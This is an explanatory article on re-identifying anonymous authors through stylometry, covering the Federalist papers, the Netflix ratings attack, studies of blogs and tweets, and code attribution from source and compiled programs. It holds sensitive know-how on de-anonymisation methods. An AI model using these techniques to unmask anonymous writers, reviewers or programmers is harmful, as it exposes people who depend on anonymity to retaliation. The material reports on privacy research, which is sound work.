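# Re-identifying the authors of anonymised writing and code with machine learning

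## How a classifier links an anonymous work to its author

Authorship attribution is the task of identifying who wrote a work whose author is unknown. It relies on stylometry, which measures writing or coding habits that differ between people but stay fairly consistent in each person. Examples include how often someone uses the word *upon*, how long their sentences are, and where they put brackets in a program. Historians and literary scholars developed these methods for disputed essays and plays. Security researchers and software engineers now also apply them to source code, usually with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones.

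The technique matters for privacy because much work circulates without its author's name. Conferences hide the names of authors and reviewers from each other, companies publish text and code without names, and some people write anonymously because they would lose their jobs if named. An anonymised artefact is a text, program, compiled file, paper or review whose publisher has removed names and other direct identifiers. Re-identification means linking such an artefact, or a pseudonymous account, to the person behind it. Researchers disagree about how often this would succeed outside a laboratory. Some hold that anonymised work stays identifiable, others that test results overstate the risk, and others that anonymity is a matter of degree and depends on who is trying to identify the author.

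### What anonymisation removes and what it leaves

Anonymising a work usually means deleting the author line, the email address, the affiliation and the account name. The style stays, since changing it would mean rewriting the work. The content also stays, including the subject, the opinions, the sources the author relies on and the events that only a few people witnessed. People often forget to remove the metadata, the information that software attaches to a file.

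Krsul and Spafford (1996), in *Authorship Analysis*, found direct clues to authorship in a collection of C programs at Purdue University. Many of the programmers used a revision control system, software that keeps successive versions of a file, and it had inserted identification strings containing a login name into their code. One graduate student's comments contained Spanish words, a clue to the writer's origin or schooling. An investigator who finds a login name doesn't need stylometry, so a study of style has to exclude such clues for its results to be meaningful.

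Pseudonymous work differs from anonymised work because a pseudonym is a lasting label. Everything under it normally comes from one person, so an investigator can pool it into a much larger sample than a single review or program would give. One successful link also exposes the whole body of work. But sometimes several people share a pseudonym. In the most famous case in the field, three men wrote as "Publius", and pooling their essays would have blurred the differences between them.

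### The steps of attribution

Attribution begins with a reference corpus, a body of work whose authorship is undisputed. In *Source Code Author Identification Based on N-gram Author Profiles*, Frantzeskou, Stamatatos and colleagues describe the task for programs as finding the most likely author among predefined candidates, using other samples of undisputed authorship. Those candidates form the candidate pool.

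The investigator then turns each work into a row of numbers, called features. For prose, these may be the rates of common words or the mean sentence length. For code, *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis, 2026), a survey of 47 studies, distinguishes lexical features (keywords, names, operators), structural features (function length, nesting depth) and syntactic features. Researchers often extract syntactic features from a syntax tree, the tree of nested statements and expressions into which a compiler parses a program.

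The simplest method then computes a distance between the anonymous work's feature values and each candidate's typical values. A trained classifier instead learns from the reference corpus which features separate the candidates, and gives those more weight. Both methods rank the candidates and give each a score. The system then returns the top name, or abstains if the top score is too weak or the second candidate's score is too close to it.

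A toy example shows the whole sequence. Suppose that author A uses three marker words 5, 3 and 8 times per 1,000 words, and author B uses them 1, 7 and 4 times. In the anonymous text the rates are 6, 2 and 9. The squared distance to each author is the sum of the squared differences:

- to A: (6 − 5)² + (2 − 3)² + (9 − 8)² = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3
- to B: (6 − 1)² + (2 − 7)² + (9 − 4)² = 25 + 25 + 25 = 75

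Author A ranks first by a wide margin. If the rates had been 3, 5 and 6, the text would be at a squared distance of 12 from both authors, and the classifier should abstain.

Word counts vary by chance. If A's long-run rate for the first word is 5 per 1,000, the counts in 1,000-word texts will vary around 5 with a standard deviation of about 2.2 (the square root of 5, on the simplest model of rare events). In a 200-word text, A would use the word once on average, and B would use it in roughly one text out of five, so a single stray use could change the result. Also, some candidate always comes out nearest, even if the true author is missing from the pool. If a third person, C, wrote the text and only A and B are in the pool, A still ranks first, with a distance of 3.

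### The Federalist papers

The case that established the method concerned the Federalist papers, 77 newspaper essays of 1787 and 1788 that urged New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison both had a claim to the same 12 essays. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) tried to determine who wrote them by counting words. They had no electronic text at first, so they cut a printed copy into single words and counted the slips, according to John D. Cook's *Analyzing the Federalist Papers* (2025). Mosteller and Wallace also thank colleagues who programmed word counts, so a machine evidently took over some of the counting.

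Function words distinguished Hamilton from Madison. These are filler words such as *by*, *to* and *upon* that a writer needs whatever the topic. Hamilton used *upon* about three times per 1,000 words, and Madison used it about once per 6,000. More obvious features failed. Sentence length was nearly identical, averaging 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison. Words tied to a subject were unreliable, because the rate of *war* depends on whether the essay is about armies or voting.

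In the simpler of their two analyses, Mosteller and Wallace weighted each word by the difference between the two authors' typical rates of using it, divided by a measure of how much each author's rate varied from paper to paper. A word therefore counted heavily if the two authors used it at different rates and each used it consistently. Mosteller and Wallace chose 20 words and set their weights using about half of the papers whose author was known, then tested them on the other half. The two authors' average scores were 6.9 standard deviations apart on the first half and 4.5 on the second. Methods perform better on the texts used to build them, so a credible test keeps some works of known authorship out of the training.

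Their main analysis used Bayes' theorem, which in this setting reads:

final odds = initial odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable a word's observed count would be under each author. Suppose that Hamilton uses *also* 0.25 times per 1,000 words and Madison 0.5 times, and that it appears four times in a 2,000-word paper. The probability of that count is 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote the paper and 0.0153 if Madison did, so the evidence favours Madison by about 10 to 1. A reader who began at even odds would end at about 10 to 1 for Madison, while a historian who began at 999 to 1 for Hamilton would still end at about 100 to 1 for Hamilton. The ratios for independent words are multiplied together, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms.

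Using counts of 30 words, Mosteller and Wallace attributed all 12 disputed papers to Madison. The odds were weakest for number 55, at 80 to 1 after corrections, and were 800 to 1 for number 56. The initial odds mattered less than the choice of statistical model for the word counts. For one Hamilton essay, switching between two plausible models changed the odds by a factor of 22,000. Mosteller and Wallace warned against taking the enormous odds at face value, since the model doesn't account for calculation errors or for one man heavily revising the other's draft.

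Later critics have challenged the reference corpus. *The Non-Traditional Case for the Authorship of the Twelve Disputed "Federalist" Papers* questions the choice of comparison texts from outside the series and points to nearly a thousand small editorial changes in the text. Some of these changes affected words used as evidence for the attribution. Mosteller and Wallace found that Hamilton had added one of the two uses of *whilst*, a Madison marker, to number 51 while preparing a later edition, and that the same edition had dropped an *upon* from number 58. Correcting the second change cut the odds for Madison by a factor of about 16. The odds remained above a million to 1, so the attribution held, but the same correction might have changed the result for a short text with weaker evidence.

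Conditions were also unusually favourable because there were two candidates, historical records made a third unlikely, and the reference corpus contained about 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison.

### Identification in bits

The more candidates there are, the more information a classifier needs to identify the author. This information is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer that halves the number of candidates. Singling out one person among N takes log₂ N bits, which is 1 bit for two candidates, about 16.6 for 100,000 people, and about 33 for the world's 8 billion.

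A clue shared by a fraction *p* of people carries −log₂ *p* bits of information, so rarer clues carry more. The digital-rights group EFF calculated that identifying one person among the 2007 world population of 6.625 billion took 32.6 bits. Knowing that someone lived in an American postal district with 452 residents supplied 23.81 bits, and knowing their birthday added 8.51, for a total of 32.32. Gender raised the total to 33.32, which was probably enough to identify one person.

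That sum is valid only to the extent that the clues are independent. Knowing which state the person lives in would add nothing, because the postal district already implies it. The information a second clue adds depends on how rare it is among people who match the first, and it may be much less rare among them than in the whole population. Likewise, a writer who prefers *whilst* will seldom write *while*, so the frequencies of the two words largely reflect one habit, and adding them as separate clues counts that habit twice. Mosteller and Wallace estimated that they should reduce the logarithm of the odds by about 9% to account for correlation between the words they used. The overlap may be far greater among writers who share a profession or a house style.

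ITIF's *33 bits nonsense* (2011), from a technology-policy think tank, complained that privacy campaigners were misusing the figure of 33 bits to argue that virtually all information should count as personally identifiable. The complaint is fair up to a point, because the figure measures the size of the population, not how many bits a particular essay carries or whether anyone holds the records to match it against.

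Odds of 80 to 1 were respectable evidence in the Federalist case, which had two candidates, but they are weak in a large pool. If 100,000 candidates are equally likely at the start and the evidence favours the true author by 80 to 1 over each of the others, the true author's probability is 80 ÷ (80 + 99,999), or about 0.08%. Partial evidence can still do harm. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Those Prying Eyes* quotes researchers discussing anonymous blogs, who said an attacker unable to name the author automatically might still narrow the pool to a few tens of candidates and inspect those by hand. Cutting 100,000 people to 20 takes about 12.3 bits of information, and other evidence can supply the remaining 4.3 needed to identify one person.

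### From prose to programs

Work on identifying programmers came later. In *Programming Style Authorship Analysis*, Oman and Cook (1989) proposed identifying them by typography and layout, much as literary scholars identified writers by their distinctive words. According to Krsul and Spafford, Oman and Cook checked 18 short programs by six authors for 15 yes-or-no markers, such as whether a Pascal program had blank lines or put comments beside the code, and reported surprisingly accurate results.

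Krsul and Spafford considered the experiment fundamentally flawed. The programs came from textbooks, where formatting software may have imposed the layout, and most of them implemented three nearly identical algorithms. The yes-or-no markers also discarded information. In almost 1,000 C files, the share of blank lines clustered around 10%, so a marker for "has blank lines" would be positive for almost everyone.

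Their own study used 88 C programs by 29 students, staff and faculty members. It measured layout (indentation, position of brackets), style (length of names and lines) and structure (lines per function, use of debugging code). The first statistical classifier attributed 73% of the programs correctly, including every program by 17 of the programmers but none by two others. One of those two always ended each block of code with a comment marking which block was closing. A human reader would easily notice this habit, but none of the measured features captured it.

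Other classifiers did far better on the same programs, with error rates below 2%, but they depended on a rescaling step that uses the author labels to find the directions in which the authors differ most. With a rescaling that ignores the labels, the same classifiers erred about a quarter of the time. With 49 measurements and about three programs per author, a rescaling that uses the labels can easily fit chance patterns in the sample, so 73% is the safer figure. That figure is also for a choice among only 29 people, which takes less than 5 bits. Krsul and Spafford considered it unlikely that anyone could pick a programmer out of millions.

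### How tests measure success

The Purdue result comes from a closed-world test, in which the true author is always in the candidate pool. In an open-world test, the true author may be missing from the pool, or there may be no pool. Authorship verification is the separate task of deciding whether two works have the same author. A university might use it when it doubts that a student wrote an assignment.

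Top-1 accuracy is how often the true author is the first guess, and top-10 accuracy how often the true author is among the first ten. Once a system may abstain, two further measures become necessary. Precision is the share of the guesses made that are right. Recall is the share of the authors who could be found that the system correctly names. Here are invented counts for an open-world test with 100 anonymous texts, where the pool contains the authors of 80:

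| Outcome | Author in pool | Author missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong name | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Abstention | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The system made 50 guesses and 40 were right, so precision is 80%. It named 40 of the 80 authors it could have found, so recall is 50%. If it had to answer every time, and the right author ranked first in 16 of the 34 abstentions in the first column, top-1 accuracy would be 70% (56 of the 80 texts) and precision would drop to 56% (56 of all 100 texts). If the right author ranked among the first ten for 72 of the 80, top-10 accuracy would be 90%. These five scores, ranging from 50% to 90%, are all correct for the same system.

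Abstention raises precision but lowers recall. Precision also depends on the match probability, which is the chance, before any comparison, that the true author is in the pool. The counts here are based on a generous match probability of 80%.

Most of the 47 studies of code that Horváth and colleagues surveyed use closed-world attribution, and only two deal with verification alone. Most published figures for code therefore apply to cases where the investigator already knows that the author is on the list. The studies most consistently report accuracy and the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is closer to the lower of the two (62% in the example).

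## The case that writing stays identifiable without a name

The view that anonymised work stays identifiable comes from research on databases, where its best-known defenders are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov. Its central idea is that a few facts can together identify someone even if none of them is unique. In their 2019 retrospective, *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, they trace this idea to papers about sixty years old.

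They argue that a company has to leave its customers' choices nearly intact if it wants outsiders to learn from them. Few customers make the same combination of choices, and adding enough noise to hide individuals would ruin the patterns that make the data useful. Writing has the same problem. A journal can delete a reviewer's name, but it has to keep the reviewer's objections because the editor needs them.

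An attacker also has outside knowledge, called auxiliary data. It might be a public profile, a remark over lunch or, in authorship attribution, the whole reference corpus. The publisher can't list this data in advance because it differs from person to person, and it keeps growing after the release as people post more under their own names. Narayanan and Shmatikov think designers of privacy protections often underestimate it.

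Nobody can recall a release once strangers have copied it, and they can wait for a better method or for the author to publish more. Writing or code that withstands every attack known on the day of its release may therefore be traced to its author years later. Identification can also expose work the author hasn't written yet. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, imagined a film fan, Alice, whose entire viewing history someone has linked to her name. If Alice later takes a new pseudonym, she can't say much about those films under it without giving herself away.

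Narayanan and Shmatikov conclude that anyone who releases data should have to show that nobody can link it to individuals. Narayanan and Edward Felten took a similar position in a dispute with defenders of de-identification. For databases, differential privacy offers a way to meet that demand by adding measured amounts of random noise to published statistics, so that no single person's record changes them much. A review or an essay released word for word has no such guarantee, so the demand, taken literally, would rule out most releases of text. How much that matters depends on whether a few ordinary facts are enough to identify someone, which Narayanan and Shmatikov first tested on film ratings.

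### Linking Netflix ratings to public profiles

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, released about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed the names and left the films, the ratings from 1 to 5 and the dates. Netflix said that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find their own records, because it had released only a sample and had altered the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov found two acquaintances in the dataset and compared their records with the ratings shown to them on Netflix's website. At most 1 of 306 ratings differed for one person and at most 5 of 229 for the other.

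Their method assumes an attacker who knows a few films that someone has rated, with approximate ratings and dates. It scores every record in the dataset, and a record's score rises for each known film whose rating and date are close to the attacker's information. Rare films count for more, because each film's weight is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated it. A film with 100 ratings therefore has 2.5 times the weight of one with 100,000. The gap is wider when measured in bits of information, since in a dataset of this size, knowing that someone rated the first film provides about 12.2 bits, compared with about 2.3 for the second.

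The method accepts the highest-scoring record as a match only if its score is far enough above the second-best. It divides the gap between the two scores by the standard deviation of all the scores, a ratio that Narayanan and Shmatikov call the eccentricity, and reports no match if the ratio is 1.5 or less. For example, if the best record scores 9, the second-best scores 4 and the standard deviation is 2, the ratio is 2.5 and the method accepts the match. If the second-best scored 7 instead, the ratio would be 1 and the method would report no match. The rule is needed because Netflix had released the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers, so the right record would often be missing. To check the rule, Narayanan and Shmatikov ran the method on randomly chosen records, then deleted each record and ran it again. With enough known films, the method usually found the record when it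 was present and reported no match when it had been deleted.

An attacker who knew eight films, two of them possibly wrong, and dates accurate to within 14 days could uniquely identify 99% of the records. Two films with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. For the rest, the attacker still lacked about 3 bits of information, roughly enough to choose among eight people, compared with 19 bits at the start. Dates helped a great deal, but even without them, six correct films out of eight identified 84% of subscribers, provided the films were outside the 500 most rated. That condition is mild, since 90% of subscribers had rated at least five such films.

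These percentages come from a simulation. Narayanan and Shmatikov took the attacker's "knowledge" from the target record itself and then blurred it, so the figures measure how distinctive the records are. In a far smaller test with real outside information, they took the public ratings of a few dozen Internet Movie Database (IMDb) users and searched for the same people in the Netflix data. They kept the number of users low to respect IMDb's terms of service. Two users matched, with eccentricities of about 28 and 15, while nearly all the others scored no more than 2. Nobody confirmed the two matches, although gaps that wide are very unlikely to arise by chance. The test does not show what share of IMDb users an attacker could find, and they called it a proof of concept.

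They matched one person's Netflix record to their IMDb ratings. From the Netflix record, they inferred political views and made strong guesses about religious ones that the IMDb ratings didn't reveal. According to press headlines collected in Narayanan's *De-anonymization*, Netflix cancelled its plans for another contest and settled a lawsuit in March 2010.

### Why the method carries over to other data

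The method isn't specific to films. It needs records with many attributes, a rule for deciding when two values are similar, and a sparse dataset, meaning one whose records seldom resemble each other. The Netflix data were very sparse. For most subscribers, no other subscriber in the dataset had a similarity above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Narayanan and Shmatikov also proved a result about how many facts an attacker needs. Take a wrong record that differs substantially from the target's, and suppose that it agrees with any one randomly chosen fact about the target with a probability below *q*. The probability that it agrees with *m* such facts is then below *q*ᵐ. With *N* records in the dataset, the probability that even one wrong record agrees with all *m* facts is below *N* × *q*ᵐ. To keep that below a tolerated error ε, the attacker needs

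*m* ≥ log(*N* ÷ ε) ÷ log(1 ÷ *q*)

If *q* is one half and ε is 1%, an attacker needs 26 facts for a dataset the size of Netflix's and 29 for one ten times larger. The number grows with the logarithm of the population, so a larger population gives little extra protection to someone if the attacker can learn a few more facts about them.

By 2019 researchers had re-identified people in location records, card payments, browsing histories and genetic data, and Narayanan and Shmatikov counted writing style and code among the successes too. In principle a writer's habits can take the place of the films, with one column for each habit, though the comparison is loose. A person's ratings of the same film on two websites will often agree, but the rate at which someone writes *since* rather than *because* varies from one text to the next, and typically supplies less than one bit of identifying information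 even when measured well. Nearly everyone uses both words, so there is no equivalent of the obscure film that only 100 people have rated. Because of these differences, re-identification had to be tested separately on prose.

### One hundred thousand blogs

*On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) tested stylometry on 100,000 blogs, when most work covered no more than a few hundred authors. Most of the blogs came from a research collection supplied by the company Spinn3r. Narayanan described the experiments for general readers in *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012).

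The team first filtered out signatures, markup and anything else that a person might not have typed. They described each post with about 1,200 numerical features. Most came from an earlier set called Writeprints and included the frequency of words in capitals and the number of words that occur exactly once. The team added others based on the grammatical structure of sentences. The only individual words they counted were function words, because they wanted to measure style and not topic. A real attacker would have no reason to ignore the topic, so in this respect the test was harder than an actual attack.

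Features this varied need to be normalised, or put on a common scale. In a 500-word post, perhaps 200 words occur only once, while the share of words in capitals might be 0.01. Without rescaling, the first number would far outweigh the second in any calculation of distance.

Narayanan's team compared "lazy" and "eager" classifiers. A lazy classifier does its work only when an anonymous text arrives, for instance by finding the nearest stored author, while an eager one learns from the labelled posts in advance. If every post is a point in a space with 1,200 dimensions, an eager classifier might look for the flat boundary, or hyperplane, that best divides one author's points from everyone else's. The team got eager classifiers to work, although some earlier researchers had thought that only simple lazy methods would. They also found that combining two very different classifiers worked better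 than using either alone. They decided when to abstain partly by using a measure much like the eccentricity from the Netflix study.

In the main test, the researchers removed a few posts from a blog, typically three, and asked which of the 100,000 blogs they had come from. The first guess was right in 20% of cases, against 0.001% for a random guess, and the right blog was among the top 20 in about 35% of cases. First-guess accuracy rose with the amount of anonymous text, from about 7.5% with one post to 25% with ten. For authors with 40 to 50 labelled posts, twice the average or more, accuracy on three anonymous posts rose to between 30% and 35%.

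When the team let the system abstain, precision rose from 20% to over 80% and recall halved. For every 1,000 anonymous samples, the system would give about 100 correct names and fewer than 25 wrong ones, and abstain on some 875. If forced to guess every time, it would give 200 correct names and 800 wrong ones. Abstention means that an attempt to unmask one particular blogger will probably get no answer, but a search for whichever bloggers are easiest to identify will produce a mostly correct list.

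Posts from the same blog share a setting and often a mood, which makes them easier to match, so the team also tried to link different blogs by the same person. They searched 3.5 million Google profiles for people who listed more than one blog, found about 2,000 pairs, and compared one blog of each pair with the other 99,999. The first guess was right about 12% of the time. When the method could abstain, precision exceeded 50%, again at half the recall. Some of the matched pairs were hard for a human reader to connect by topic or style. This test is closer than the same-blog one to a real case, in which someone blogs about cooking under their own name and about politics under another. It still leaves out people who try to keep two identities apart, since everyone in the sample had listed both blogs on a public profile.

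### Why the slow fall in accuracy mattered more than the 20%

Narayanan's account put more weight on how gently accuracy declined as the pool grew than on the method's first guess being wrong four times out of five, which on its own could reassure an anonymous blogger. If a method is right 90% of the time among 300 candidates and its accuracy falls in inverse proportion to the size of the pool, it will be right about 0.27% of the time among 100,000. Stylometry would then be useful only for small cases such as the Federalist papers, and the number of possible writers would protect everyone else on the internet. The actual accuracy among 100,000 was still 20%, in line with the slow decline that the logarithm in the Netflix proof would lead one to expect.

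If accuracy declines only gently as the pool of candidates grows, any gain from better features, longer samples or knowledge of the topic carries over from small pools to large ones. Narayanan therefore called the results early lower bounds, and was confident that the algorithms would keep working as the pool grew further. This was an extrapolation, because a pool of 100 million is a thousand times larger than any the team tried.

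Other data give the extrapolation mixed support. *Authorship identification under domain shift*, a survey that covers work up to 2026, compares two older studies that used sequences of three characters as features. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% with two authors to 46% with 10,000 bloggers in one study, and from about 80% with two authors to about 11% with 145 in the other. Results for online reviews fall in between. *Foundational Study on Authorship Attribution of Japanese Web Reviews for Actor Analysis* (2026) used 186 reviews per author and reports that the correct author was among the top 10 candidates around 95% of the time for pools of up to 100 authors and 74% of the time for 1,000. With 1,000 authors, the top candidate was correct about 51% of the time. How fast accuracy falls depends heavily on the kind of text and the amount per author, so the blog result doesn't establish a general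 rule.

### Short messages, many per author

People post a great many tweets, so stylometry can have plenty of text to work with even when each was limited to 140 characters. In *Are 140 Characters Enough?*, Almishari, Kaafar and colleagues (2014) studied 8,262 Twitter accounts with at least 2,000 tweets each over about six months of 2009, and another 10,000 accounts with 300 to 400 tweets each. From each account, they set aside up to 100 randomly chosen tweets as the anonymous sample and treated the rest as the account's known writing.

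Their classifier was simple. It estimated how often each account used each of the 676 possible pairs of letters, then added up the logarithms of those probabilities over the anonymous tweets, treating the pairs as independent. With 100 anonymous tweets, its first guess was right for 95% of the prolific accounts and 87% of the others. Using only the frequencies of the 26 single letters still gave 74% for the prolific accounts.

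Such crude features work because chance variation shrinks as text accumulates. If a letter makes up 2% of what someone writes, its share in five full-length tweets typically strays from that by about half a percentage point. In 100 full-length tweets it strays by about 0.12 points, so much smaller differences between people become measurable. Even with only five anonymous tweets, the letter-pair classifier placed the right account in the top ten for over 67% of the prolific users. Pool size hardly mattered by comparison, since going from 1,000 accounts to the full set lowered top-1 accuracy by at most 4 points among the prolific users and 7 among the rest.

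There are two reasons to discount the 95% figure. First, letter pairs reflect topic as well as style, because someone who often mentions the same football club also repeats the letters of its name. Second, few people posted that much. Only 0.05% of accounts in the original data had 2,000 tweets or more, while 73% had ten or fewer.

Matching two halves of one account is also easier than linking two accounts that a person runs separately. *Are 140 Characters Enough?* therefore includes a test on 14 people who had publicly said they ran several accounts, usually a general one and one devoted to a single subject. Among the thousands of other accounts, the first guess was correct for all 14 people once the anonymous sample exceeded 20 tweets. However, 14 successes out of 14 are still compatible with a true rate of about 80%, and people who announce their second account may make little effort to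 write differently in it.

### What the early tests took for granted

The blog and tweet studies all used writing that people hadn't tried to disguise. Narayanan conceded that changing one's style by hand appeared to be enough to defeat the 2012 attack. Every anonymous sample also had its true author in the candidate pool. The abstention rule for blogs was trained to withhold weak guesses, but nobody tested whether it would withhold a guess when the true author was missing, as Narayanan and Shmatikov had tested their Netflix attack with deleted records. The attacker also had labelled samples, on average 20 posts per blogger. Someone who has never published under a known name can't be found by comparison with a reference corpus.

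These conditions limit what the percentages show about an attack today, but they do less to weaken the argument that released text can't be recalled. A blogger who adopts a new style can't change the old posts that other people have copied. An author who is missing from every reference corpus now may later publish under their own name, which would provide samples to compare with the anonymous text.

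The studies are out of date as measures of what an attacker can do. Researchers have since replaced hand-picked features with neural networks that learn their own. *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution* (2025) tested such networks on 111,396 Reddit users. Lermen and colleagues (2026) used language models, which can also draw on what a person writes about.

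## The case that source code and compiled programs stay identifiable

There are usually many ways to write a program that does a given job, and programmers tend to choose among them by habit. These habits can identify a programmer even though programming languages have a strict grammar, many projects prescribe how their code must look, and a compiler discards much of what a human reader would recognise. Narayanan, who worked on the blog study, also took part in two studies of how well such habits identify a programmer. Both reported far higher accuracy than the 20% on blogs, though in much smaller candidate pools.

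### Layout, names and structure

Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code*, divide the clues in source code into three layers. The layout layer includes indentation, spacing and bracket position. The lexical layer covers the programmer's choice of words and symbols, such as variable and function names or a preference for one data type over another. The syntactic layer covers how the programmer combines and nests loops, conditions and calculations.

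Common tools affect these layers differently. A formatter rewrites the layout according to fixed rules, and a renaming tool replaces the names the programmer invented.

| Layer | After a formatter | After renaming | After compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Mostly gone | Unchanged | Gone |
| Names and other words | Unchanged | Invented names gone, keywords and library names left | Mostly gone, though some function names may remain |
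| Structure | Unchanged | Unchanged | Altered, but partly recoverable |

Here are two functions in the language C that compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers:

```
int gcd(int first, int second)
{
    // Euclid's algorithm
    while (second != 0)
    {
        int rest = first % second;
        first = second;
        second = rest;
    }
    return first;
}

int G(int x,int y){
  if(y==0) return x;
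  return G(y,x%y); }
```

Anyone could tell these two authors apart by the brackets, the spacing and the length of the names. A formatter, a renaming tool and the deletion of the comment remove all of those differences:

```
int f(int a, int b) {
    while (b != 0) {
        int c = a % b;
        a = b;
        b = c;
    }
    return a;
}

int f(int a, int b) {
    if (b == 0)
        return a;
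    return f(b, a % b);
}
```

The first author still repeats the calculation in a loop, while the second has the function call itself. Their simplified syntax trees look like this:

```
Function                Function
├─ While                ├─ If
│  ├─ !=                │  ├─ ==
│  ├─ Declare           │  └─ Return
│  │  └─ %              └─ Return
│  ├─ Assign               └─ Call
│  └─ Assign                  └─ %
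└─ Return
```

A classifier can count the pairs of directly connected nodes. The two trees contain 11 different pairs between them and share only one, a function with a return statement directly under it. A single function is weak evidence, because if half of all programmers would write the loop, that choice supplies only one bit of information about who wrote it. An attacker therefore needs habits that recur across many programs. Compilation can also erase this difference, because an optimising compiler may turn the second function's call to itself into a loop.

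### Syntax trees and 1,600 contestants

Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015) were the first to use such trees to attribute code on a large scale, in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*. Their parser could handle incomplete C and C++ code. From each tree they recorded how often each type of node and each pair of connected nodes occurred, and how deep in the tree each type of node sat. They gave extra weight to constructs that few authors used, as the Netflix attack did with rare films. The node pairs were the most informative features, and in most cases they worked about as well alone as the full set did.

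With layout and word counts added, 250 authors produced about 120,000 features, most of them zero for any given file. A rare word can identify an author by pure chance in data like these, so the team kept only features with a positive information gain:

information gain = H(author) − H(author | feature)

H is the uncertainty about the author, in bits, before or after learning the feature's value. For 250 equally likely authors, it starts at about 8 bits. A habit that half the authors always have and the other half never have would reduce it to about 7, a gain of one bit. Only 928 features passed the test. Of these, 44% were syntactic, 1% concerned layout, and the rest were lexical.

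The classifier was a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees (unrelated to syntax trees). Each decision tree applies a series of tests to a file, such as whether a certain node pair occurs more than twice, and then predicts its author. The method trains each tree on a different random sample of the files and picks each test from a few randomly chosen features, so that the trees don't all make the same mistakes. Each of the 300 trees votes for one author. The author with the most votes wins, and the winner's share of the votes serves as a measure of confidence. With 1,600 candidates, the votes can be spread across as many as 300 of them, so the right author can win with a small share.

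The programs came from Google Code Jam, an annual contest in which everyone in a round gets the same problems. This controls for content. If Alice writes a project's user interface and Bob its network code, a classifier can tell them apart by what their code does, without learning anything about style. In the main test, 250 contestants had all solved the same nine problems. The team trained the classifier on everyone's solutions to eight of them, about 550 lines per person, and tested it on their solutions to the ninth. The classifier attributed 95% of these 250 programs correctly, compared with 0.4% for random guessing.

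The same features gave 97% accuracy on 250 contestants from another year, which suggests that the earlier figure wasn't inflated by picking features that happened to suit the first 250 people. Accuracy rose to 98% when the team mixed contestants and problems from several years, perhaps because the classifier could also use what each program was for.

In the best-known result, for 1,600 contestants, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues report an accuracy of 94% in their summary and 92.83% in their detailed comparison with earlier work. These contestants came from seven years of the contest and hadn't all faced the same problems, so the result is less strictly controlled than the main test. The gain of 3 points from mixing the years suggests that content explains only a small part of the accuracy.

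Abuhamad and colleagues later reached 96% accuracy with 1,600 developers, according to Horlboge and colleagues. Abuhamad's team used a neural network to derive features from how often terms occur in the code, then passed these to a random forest. The words in a program evidently identify its author very well without a syntax tree, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that a classifier relies on the code's structure.

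Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested this more directly by removing groups of features. Among 62 programmers, accuracy was 98% with all features, 96% with only the syntactic ones and 89% without the syntactic ones. The "syntactic" group included the words at the ends of the tree's branches, so names still played some part. The team also ran programs by 20 people through a commercial tool that replaces names and comments and removes spaces. Accuracy stayed at about 99%, as expected if structure is what mostly identifies a programmer. A much more drastic tool, which restructures the program itself, lowered accuracy but made the code unreadable and nine times slower.

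Some of the other results make identification look easier, and one makes it look harder:

- **Skill.** On seven easy problems, accuracy was 96% for people who went on to solve 14 problems and 91% for people who solved only those seven. More capable programmers seem to have more distinctive habits.
- **Time.** The team trained the classifier on the 2012 programs of 25 people and tested it on one program each from 2014. It got 24 of the 25 right.
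- **Language.** With 229 Python programmers, accuracy was only 54%. The team used only syntactic features there, and a parser that couldn't handle incomplete code.

All of this is contest code, which one person writes in a hurry without a style guide. Horváth and colleagues found that the field relies heavily on a few benchmark datasets.

### Recovering style from an executable

Many programs are distributed only as executables, the machine instructions that a compiler produces. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2015, final version 2018), Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether an author's habits are still detectable in executables. An earlier team had reached 51% accuracy with 191 programmers.

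Their method reverses the compilation as far as possible. A disassembler translates the bytes of the executable into readable machine instructions and recovers any text and function names left in the file. The analysis then maps the possible routes through the program, which shows where it branches and loops. A decompiler reconstructs something resembling the original C code, from which a parser can build syntax trees. The reconstruction is crude, and 70 lines of source code typically become about 900.

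For 100 programmers with nine programs each, this gave about 705,000 features, and a random forest using all of them was right a little over 30% of the time. Keeping only the features with a positive information gain left fewer than 2,000 and raised accuracy to 90%. The team then removed features that duplicated each other, which left 53 and raised accuracy to 96%. The same 53 features also gave 96% on a different set of 100 programmers, so they aren't peculiar to the first group.

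Accuracy fell slowly as the team added candidates:

| Candidates | 20 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 99% | 96% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 83% | 83% |

From 100 candidates upwards, each doubling of the pool lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points. The attacker also needed few samples. With 100 candidates, accuracy was 65% with one known program per person and 91% with three.

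Style survives compilation, which is surprising because decompiled code doesn't look much like the original. Caliskan and colleagues measured an average similarity of only 0.35, where 1 means identical proportions of each feature. When they trained a model to predict the original features from the decompiled ones, its predictions scored 0.81 on the same scale. They attribute this to compilers changing code in regular ways, so that a habit in the source leaves a consistent trace in the executable even if the trace looks nothing like the habit. The 0.81 somewhat overstates how well the model works, since the correlation between predicted and true values for individual features averaged 0.32. But an attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the source as long as one author's programs leave similar traces, and the 96% accuracy is direct evidence that they do.

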